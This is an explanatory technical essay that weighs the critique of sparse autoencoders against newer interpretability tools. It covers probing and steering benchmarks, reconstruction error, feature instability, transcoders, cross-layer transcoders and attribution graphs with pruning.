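# Whether transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs answer the critique of sparse autoencoders

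## The critique of sparse autoencoders and the tests behind it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs became popular from 2023 on in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI trained them on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large public collection, Gemma Scope, for its open Gemma 2 models.

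In 2025 several groups compared SAEs with much simpler methods on practical tasks, and the SAEs mostly did worse. By then researchers had built other tools on the same idea, including transcoders, which imitate a step of the model's computation, and crosscoders, which cover several layers or several models at once. Critics have made several separate complaints about SAEs, so we have to check separately whether the newer tools answer each one.

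### Activations, superposition and the autoencoder

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of numbers called an activation. This vector has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model used in several of the experiments below. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately through a wide set of hidden units called neurons. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, which every later layer reads.

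The obvious way to read such a model would be neuron by neuron. This works badly, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations and lets the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. In symbols, an activation $x$ with $n$ entries is a sum

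$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where the $f_j$ are the concept directions, $m$ is much larger than $n$, and most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero.

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions from activations alone. Its encoder turns the activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

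Each entry of $z$ belongs to one feature. The feature has a direction it reads (a row of $W_{enc}$) and a direction it writes (a column of $W_{dec}$), and the function $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. The dictionary of features is much larger than the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical ratio of 32, which for Gemma-2-2B comes to 73,728 features. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

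$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy training gives up for sparsity. Later designs enforce sparsity more directly. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest feature activations, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active at one token position. In many of the experiments below, L0 is between about ten and a few hundred.

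Training needs no labels. Afterwards a person or, more usually now, another language model writes a short description of a feature based on the texts on which it is most active. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts these descriptions for the Gemma Scope SAEs.

The SAE training loss has no term for meaning or for what the model later does with the activation. SAE researchers hoped that an accurate, sparse reconstruction would use the model's own directions, and most of the critique consists of reasons to doubt this.

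### Linear probes, the main rival

Researchers who already know which concept to look for can use a linear probe, an older method that takes less compute than an SAE. A linear probe is a simple classifier, typically logistic regression, fitted to activations from labelled examples. It learns one weight per entry of the activation and outputs a probability that the concept is present. Sparse probing fits the same kind of classifier to a small number $k$ of SAE features or neurons, chosen because their average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. If a single SAE feature is enough to classify the examples well, the dictionary has isolated the concept.

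The studies below mostly report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Probes and SAEs do different jobs, since a probe needs labels and an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to label. Researchers compare them anyway because no one has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so no one can check directly whether an SAE has found them. The comparison tests usefulness instead, since an SAE that has found the model's concepts ought to help with some task that people can score without reference to interpretability.

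### Four charges

1. **Practical tasks.** SAEs lose to simple baselines on jobs such as classifying text from activations or steering a model's output.
2. **Reconstruction error.** SAEs fail to rebuild part of each activation, and that part may hold what matters.
3. **Non-canonical features.** The features depend on choices made in training. They split, absorb one another and change with the random seed, so they can hardly be the model's own units.
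4. **Representation without computation.** SAEs describe what a model represents at one point, and leave out how it computes one representation from another.

### Charge 1: practical tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence entails another. They trained probes on the activation at the last token of each text, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For the baselines, they applied five methods to the raw activation: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

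With many SAEs and many settings to try, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some dataset by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes to the baseline methods. For each dataset, they chose the best method on validation data and scored only that method on held-out test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than when SAE probes were excluded.

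That alone would not be damning. With plenty of clean data, a readable set of features has little to add. The authors expected more from difficult conditions and tried four of them:

- scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples;
- class imbalance, with positives making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples;
- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped;
- shifted data, where the test texts differ in kind from the training texts.

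When data were scarce or classes were imbalanced, average performance did not improve, even though the procedure chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets. Validation data would be misleading when labels were flipped or texts shifted, so the authors compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better under label noise and often generalised worse to the shifted texts.

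For example, the task in one of the shifted datasets was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. One SAE feature, described as marking mentions of living rooms, did this in English with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the test sentences, its AUC dropped to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. The feature was closer to a detector of an English phrase than of the concept a reader would infer from its label.

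An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's maximum over all tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the last token. When they added one that learns which tokens to weight, the share fell to 8.7%.

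An SAE feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences also led the authors to suspect that CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammaticality judgements, contained many wrong labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the dataset's labels. Logistic regression then found the same kind of error. But on the mislabelled sentences, a classifier using only that SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because a one-feature classifier has little capacity to learn the labellers' mistakes.

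Newer SAE designs made little difference. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was small relative to the scatter and not statistically significant.

The negative result with the largest consequences came from the Google DeepMind team that had built Gemma Scope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which describes an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They chose this task partly because they thought SAEs might have an advantage in it. The training set included harmful requests, ordinary requests, requests wrapped in four jailbreaks (texts that try to get a model past its own refusals), and innocent requests that looked harmful, such as asking only how many words a harmful-looking text contains. The test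 set drew its requests from other sources and used two jailbreaks absent from training, so a probe that had only memorised the look of the training jailbreaks would fail on it.

Smith and colleagues found that classifiers restricted to a few SAE features carried over worse to the new jailbreaks than a plain linear probe did. They had expected the opposite, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would have less room to fit accidents of the training data. The linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unseen jailbreaks. Single SAE features did much worse and failed to fit even the training data. A probe using around twenty SAE features fitted the training data well, but its performance dropped distinctly more on the new jailbreaks than the linear probe's did. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

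SAEs did help in one way, by revealing formatting quirks that separated the harmful from the harmless data. The team removed those quirks before making the comparison. They note that this may have made the linear probes look better, since the probes might otherwise have relied on the quirks.

Smith and colleagues then announced that their team would deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs. They based the decision on this experiment, parallel negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, and known defects of the features themselves. They also wrote that SAEs were not useless and that they would keep using them for exploratory debugging. They thought transcoders and crosscoders were unlikely to be a game-changer any time soon, but this was a forecast, as the probing experiments had used only SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, questioned the test itself, replying that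 even a perfect SAE might not yield better probes.

Both of these studies concern detection. Features can also be used for steering, in which a researcher changes the activation while the model runs, for instance by adding a feature's write direction to the residual stream, to move the output towards a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on detection and steering at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each. A judge model gave every steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low rating on any one of them lowers the overall score sharply.

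The averages below come from Wu and colleagues. Difference in means subtracts the average activation when the concept is absent from the average when it is present. LoRA is a light form of finetuning.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not applicable | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
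| SAE, feature taken from its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The SAEs do badly here, but the results are more mixed than the paper's subtitle ("Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders") suggests. The linear probe, nearly the best detector, steers worse than the SAE. The SAE's detection score also rises from 0.695 to 0.917 when labelled examples are used to choose the feature, so much of the deficit in detection came from poor labels and not from the dictionary. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels favour single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But simple word counts reach 0.914 on the same data, and the features chosen using labelled examples steered no better than the original ones.

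*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the critique. It replaced the automatic labels with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each forum, Jørgensen and Hansen scored how well the activity of each SAE feature matched each tag, filtered for features with a measurable effect on the model's output, and kept the fifty best matches. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored far higher than SAE steering had in AxBench and, on several forums, roughly matched AxBench's LoRA score, but prompting still scored higher.

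The comparison with LoRA is loose, because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's own concepts and layers, and the simpler labels raised the scores for prompting too. The method also needs labelled data, so it loses the main advantage an SAE has over supervised methods. Still, Jørgensen and Hansen make it hard to argue that SAE features are inherently poor tools for controlling a model. Charge 1 is largely unchanged for detection, but how far SAEs fall behind on steering depends a good deal on who labels the features and how.

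### Charge 2: reconstruction error

An SAE never reconstructs its input exactly. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, fully trained SAEs with 160 active features explained about 85% of the variance of activations at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The other 15% is in the reconstruction error, the vector $x - \hat{x}$, which would not matter if it were only noise.

The harmful-intent experiment gives direct evidence that what the SAE leaves out is more than noise. Besides probing the features, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. On the unseen jailbreaks, these probes did significantly worse than probes on the residual stream, so the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. This loss may explain part of the apparent failure on practical tasks (charge 1), since a probe on SAE features has no access to the discarded information.

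Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give a reason to doubt that training larger dictionaries will solve the problem of reconstruction error. They divided the error of a Gemma Scope SAE into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder, then trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part had a higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable features. If that part had consisted mostly of concepts the original SAE had not learned, the new SAE should have been able to learn them. The result suggests, but does not prove, that some of the error is not a sparse sum of directions, which is the only form an SAE can express.

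Researchers often work around the reconstruction error. When Jørgensen and Hansen steer a model, they compute the error on the original activation, change one feature, and add the error back unchanged, so that the activation differs only by the edit. This protects the model's performance, but whatever the error contains still affects the output and remains unexplained.

### Charge 3: non-canonical features

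The details of training strongly affect which features an SAE finds, though they should matter little if SAEs found a model's own concepts. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, so the apparent number of concepts depends on the chosen dictionary size. Features also absorb one another. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for animals and another for dogs. Both ought to be active on the word "dog", but the sparsity penalty is lower if the dog feature alone is active and writes the animal direction as well. The animal feature then stays inactive on dogs, and a person who relies on its label will be wrong about them without any warning. Smith and colleagues saw some progress on absorption in Matryoshka SAEs, a later design that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size and seems to reduce the problem substantially.

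The simplest check is to train the same SAE twice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) did this, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The newer TopK design was less stable than the older ReLU design with the loss given above, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's features are a practically useful way to divide up the space of activations, but should not be read as a complete list of what the model uses.

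*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one reappears in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones each had a weak effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text, so the 30% figure probably overstates how much of the useful content changes between runs. In a synthetic model with known features, instability arose where several true features shared a low-dimensional subspace. SAEs repeatedly found the subspace but divided it up differently each time. Interpreting a single feature therefore remains difficult wherever features share a subspace in this way.

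Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores distinguish a good dictionary from an arbitrary one. They began with artificial data built from known features, which were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 were active at a time, and, as in real text, some were common and most were rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including Matryoshka SAEs, recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. An SAE can therefore get a respectable reconstruction score while missing nearly all of the features.

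Real activations have no known correct features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs with restricted training. One version kept the write directions fixed at random values throughout training, and another did the same with the read directions. A third, milder version let each write direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above (an angle of at most about 37 degrees). The researchers then ran the standard evaluations, including an interpretability score and a test of causal editing. For the score, one language model describes a feature and a second uses the description to predict where the feature is active. The editing test checks, for example, whether changing the features for "Paris" can alter the country a model assigns to the city without altering the language it assigns.

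In the headline comparison, the trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability against 0.87 for handicapped SAEs, 0.72 against 0.69 on sparse probing with a single feature, and 0.72 against 0.73 on causal editing. The handicapped scores do not all come from the same SAE. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the 0.69 comes from a version with fixed write directions, which scored only about 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 comes from the milder version, which scored 0.66 on probing. The gap in single-feature probing was wider at layer 19, where the trained JumpReLU SAE reached 0.81 and the best handicapped version 0.74. Across all the repeated comparisons, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 cases on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

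So training does achieve something. But the study shows that a good score is weak evidence of a good dictionary, because a largely random dictionary can score almost as well. With tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. They add that the same check would work for transcoders and crosscoders, but that they have not run it on either.

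### Charge 4: representation without computation

The fourth charge follows from the loss function and would hold even if every experiment above had had the opposite result. An SAE is trained to reconstruct an activation, and its loss does not involve the weights that produced the activation or the weights that process it next. Even a perfect SAE, with no reconstruction error and the same features for every seed, would only list the concepts present at each layer and token. It would not show how the model gets from one layer's list to the next.

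Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and finds a feature for Paris active in the first and a feature for France active in the second. This doesn't show that the first caused the second. The MLP has thousands of neurons, and each applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs. How much the Paris feature contributes to the France feature depends on which neurons are active, and that depends on the rest of the input. The researcher can switch the Paris feature off and measure what happens to the France feature, but the result holds only for that prompt. The researcher can't read a fixed connection strength from the weights and apply it to other prompts.

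This matters for the goals that interpretability researchers cite most often. Smith and colleagues argued that debugging strange failures or detecting deception may not require all of a model's true features, and that a decent approximation to its computation could be enough. An SAE approximates activations rather than computation. Transcoders also use a sparse dictionary, but they learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, so the dictionary approximates the MLP's computation, which an SAE leaves unexplained.

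## How transcoders and attribution graphs work

Transcoders bear most directly on charge 4, because a transcoder replaces an MLP and lets a researcher connect one readable feature to another without going through the MLP's neurons. An attribution graph collects those connections for a single prompt and traces them from the input tokens to the model's next word.

### What lies between two SAE features

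The difficulty behind charge 4 is the MLP that lies between two SAE features, such as the Paris and France features above. A common way to measure how much the earlier feature contributes to the later one is to multiply its activation by a gradient. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wrote this out to show where the trouble lies:

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

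Here $z$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $z'$ is the activation of the later one, and $y$ is the activity of the MLP between them. The last factor, $\partial y/\partial z$, is computed through the MLP's neurons and changes with the prompt.

For example, suppose a neuron outputs its total input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, and the earlier feature adds 1 to the input. If the rest of the prompt contributes 2, the neuron's output rises from 2 to 3. If the rest contributes −3, the total rises from −3 to −2, and the output stays at zero.

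Dunefsky and colleagues point out that averaging over many prompts doesn't solve this, because the average doesn't show how much the connection matters on any one prompt.

### The transcoder

Other researchers had already suggested training a sparse network to imitate an MLP, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore the idea in detail. Their transcoder has one hidden layer, much wider than the MLP's own, in which few units are active at a time. If $x$ is the MLP's input, the transcoder computes

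$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. An SAE has the same equations, and its loss differs only in the target, which is the input $x$ itself. A transcoder has to match the MLP's output instead:

$$L_{TC} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A transcoder is trained on pairs of MLP inputs and outputs, recorded while the original model processes text, so it can't succeed by copying its input. Each feature reads a direction in the MLP's input and writes a direction in its output, and the two can mean different things. For example, a single feature could read "Paris" and write "France".

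The connection between features then becomes simple, because the residual stream is a running sum. When feature $i$ is active in an early layer, it adds its write direction, scaled by its activation, to that sum. Feature $j$ in a later layer reads the sum by taking a dot product with its own read direction. At a single token position, the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is therefore

$$z_i \,\bigl(f_{dec,i} \cdot f_{enc,j}\bigr)$$

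The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. SAEs could not provide this fixed connection strength. The nonlinearity remains, but only at the point where each feature switches on.

Dunefsky and colleagues used the same method to guess what a feature does without looking at any text. They took the dot product of the feature's read direction with each vocabulary token's embedding, the vector the model first uses to represent that token. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

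All of this describes the transcoder's weights. It is informative about the original MLP only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP's outputs closely and computes them by the same steps.

### The skip transcoder

Sparsity limits what a transcoder can imitate. For any fixed set of active neurons, an MLP built from ReLU neurons acts as a linear map, and that map can have a high rank, meaning that it handles many independent directions at once. A transcoder with 32 active features acts locally as a map of rank 32 at most. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed a second path around the sparse features to make up the difference:

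$$f(x) = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}$$

The matrix $W_{skip}$ is a linear map with no sparsity requirement. Paulo and colleagues initialized $W_{dec}$ and $W_{skip}$ to zero and set $b_{dec}$ to the average MLP output, so that the network began as a constant function. TopK fixes the number of active features (they tried 32, 64 and 128), so the loss is just the squared error, with no sparsity penalty.

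They believe that the skip path handles the nearly linear part of the MLP, so the features can learn the rest. But $W_{skip}$ is a dense matrix with no features to label, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work. The skip path may also cause trouble in circuit tracing. In a joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspected that skip paths carry the errors of earlier layers forward.

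### The cross-layer transcoder

Each transcoder described so far imitates one MLP and writes only to that MLP's output. Tracing a computation through the whole model requires one transcoder per layer, and the same concept tends to appear in many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found an extreme case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the correct completion is "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the traced computation included a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next.

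Anthropic's solution, in its main methods paper on the subject, was the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. On the Copenhagen prompt, the whole chain collapsed into features at layer 1.

The encoder at layer $\ell$ turns the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ into feature activations:

$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell})$$

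JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The estimate of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier layers:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,z^{\ell'}$$

A feature at layer 3 has one read direction and one activation, but a separate write direction for layer 3 and each later layer. The estimate for layer 5 is the sum of what the features in layers 1 to 5 write there.

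All the layers train together on one loss, which has a reconstruction term and a sparsity term:

$$L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\bigl(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\bigr)$$

In the sums, $L$ is the number of layers and $N$ is the number of features per layer. $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all the write directions of feature $i$, joined end to end into one vector. The penalty must include this vector's length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every write direction to match.

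The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. The L1 penalty of the original SAE grows in proportion to the activation, so it pushes strong activations down even when the feature belongs there. With tanh, strengthening an already strong activation adds almost nothing to the loss, and the penalty comes close to a count of active features. The constant $c$ sets how soon the curve flattens. Each feature also has only one penalty term, however many layers it writes to, which favours one shared feature over several copies.

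CLTs are large because a CLT for a model with $L$ MLPs needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, whereas per-layer transcoders need $L$. Ameisen and colleagues worked mainly with a small 18-layer research model, which has 17 MLPs, so its CLT needs 153 decoder matrices. They trained CLTs with up to 10 million features in total on this model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For open models, they estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma-2-2B would take roughly 210 hours on one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip), and one with 5 million features on Gemma-2-9B about 3,844 hours.

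They thought the CLT was worth the extra resources because the resulting graphs are simpler. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But they stress that the CLT is optional. Per-layer transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, can replace it in every step below.

### From transcoder to replacement model

Once every MLP has a trained transcoder, a researcher can run the model with the transcoders' estimates in place of the MLPs' outputs. Ameisen and colleagues call this the replacement model. Attention works as before. The estimates are inexact, and the errors build up from layer to layer because each transcoder receives inputs that earlier ones have distorted. Even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of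 the test prompts.

A replacement that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its internal activity, and make three adjustments:

- **Error terms.** At every layer and token position, they subtract the transcoder's estimate from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant.
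- **Attention patterns.** An attention head first computes how much each token position should draw on each earlier one, and then moves information accordingly. The computation of this pattern is nonlinear, while the moving is linear once the pattern is known. They hold the pattern at its recorded values.
- **Normalisation.** The model rescales the residual stream before each part reads it, dividing by a number that depends on the stream itself. They hold this number at its recorded value too.

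The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model exactly. This match is no evidence that the transcoder is good, because even a useless transcoder would produce it, with very large error terms. The guarantee covers only the one unmodified prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at a chosen point and diverges from it elsewhere.

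The only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model is each feature's threshold, so the effects between features add linearly. Getting this linearity means leaving attention partly unexplained, since an attribution graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on one prompt. It has four types of node:

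- the embeddings of the prompt's tokens;
- the active features, one node for each feature at each token position;
- the error terms, known in the graph as error nodes;
- the output logits, which are the scores the model gives to candidate next tokens.

Edges start at tokens, features and error nodes, and end at features and logits. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the method explains where an error came from. The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

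$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is its virtual weight. No single parameter of the original model holds this weight. It adds up all the linear routes from what the source writes to what the target reads:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \bigl(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\bigr)^{T} J_{\ell}\; W_{enc,t}$$

The sum runs over the layers to which the source writes before the target reads. $J_{\ell}$ is the Jacobian of the model with its nonlinear parts frozen. It maps a change in the residual stream at the source's token position and layer $\ell$ to the resulting change at the target's position and layer. It includes the direct path along the residual stream and every path through attention heads, with each head's contribution scaled by its frozen attention weight. With per-layer transcoders, the sum has only one term,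 and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form for a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images. If the source and target are at the same token and attention plays no part, that term is essentially the dot product that Dunefsky and colleagues use.

The incoming edges of a feature add up exactly to its preactivation, the number that must exceed a threshold for the feature to activate. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to image-generating diffusion models, explains that researchers decompose the preactivation rather than the activation because only the preactivation is a plain sum of its sources, and because it still has a meaningful value when the feature is inactive.

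The software finds the edges by running one backward pass through the model from each target. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of active features, and can be large on a long prompt. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and extend the graph only through the features that most influence the output.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a target feature has a threshold of 1.0 and four sources: two earlier features, a token and an error node.

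| Source | Activation × virtual weight | Edge weight | Share of absolute inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3.0 × 0.5 | 1.5 | 54% |
| Feature B | 2.0 × (−0.2) | −0.4 | 14% |
| Token | not applicable | 0.3 | 11% |
| Error node | not applicable | 0.6 | 21% |

The edges sum to 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.0. This is above the threshold, so JumpReLU passes the value on unchanged and the feature's activation is also 2.0.

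The absolute values of the feature's incoming edges sum to 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8. The error node, which nobody can interpret, supplies 0.6 of this, so the graph leaves about 21% of the feature's input unexplained. Measured against the net total of 2.0, the share would be 30%. Absolute values are the usual choice because positive and negative edges can cancel, and a feature with strong inputs of both signs might otherwise seem to have hardly any input.

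An edge is a source's exact share of the sum on this prompt, but it does not by itself predict what happens when a researcher removes that source, because the threshold makes the target feature's response nonlinear. In the example, removing the error node would lower the sum to 1.4, and the target feature would still be active, only more weakly. Removing feature A would lower the sum to 0.5, which is below the threshold. The target feature would then switch off and its activation would fall by 2.0, although the edge from A is only 1.5.

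### Connections that hold for every prompt

The part of a virtual weight that runs straight along the residual stream does not depend on the prompt. In principle, a researcher could calculate it for every pair of features to get a wiring diagram of the whole model. Dunefsky and colleagues were drawn to transcoders mainly for this reason, but producing such a diagram at scale has proved harder than one would expect from the formula.

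Interference makes the weights between features hard to interpret. Millions of features read from and write to the same residual stream, so almost every pair has a nonzero weight, including pairs that are never active together. The weight between such a pair can be large and still have no effect on the model's behavior. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the features most strongly connected to one that promotes the names of games, many were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

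They tried to filter these out by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_i]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the fixed weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. Many more of the top connections then made sense. But the correction can also lift a minute weight to the top of the list if the two features often occur together, and it handles inhibition badly, since a feature that reliably suppresses another will seldom be active alongside it.

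The method worked best on a narrow domain. On sums of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible problems, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, features for "6 + 9" and for "7 + 8" both fed features that promote numbers ending in 5. So transcoders supply the fixed connection strengths that SAEs lack, but researchers still need activation statistics to interpret those strengths in most of the model. The connection strengths also leave out everything that travels through attention. For these reasons, most published work studies one prompt at a time.

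### Pruning the graph

An attribution graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Most of them hardly affect the output, so Ameisen and colleagues automatically remove the weakest.

They first replace every edge weight by its absolute value and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. In the worked example, this gives the percentages in the last column of the table. Call the resulting matrix $N$. An entry of $N$ is the influence of one node on another in a single step, an entry of $N^2$ is the influence over all two-step paths, and so on. The total influence over paths of any length is

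$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series always comes to an end, because edges only run forward through the model. If the target feature in the example supplied half of the inflow to an output logit, its error node would influence that logit by 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.11, through this path.

They then rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. A similar step keeps the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand. For one prompt about an acronym, the default node threshold of 80% left 55 nodes, while 95% left 236 and 70% left 27.

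Researchers can also get a small graph by training a sparser transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues compared this with pruning on GPT-2 and found that a mixture of the two worked best. They recommend training with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the excess.

The influence score discards signs, so two strong inputs that cancel each other both count as important. It is a rough guide to which parts of the graph to examine more closely, and the later steps are needed to establish what those parts do.

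### Grouping features by hand

A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes, many of which have nearly the same role. The main example in Ameisen and colleagues is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different spellings or contexts. For this prompt, only the word's initial D matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. The researchers merge them into one group, which they call a supernode.

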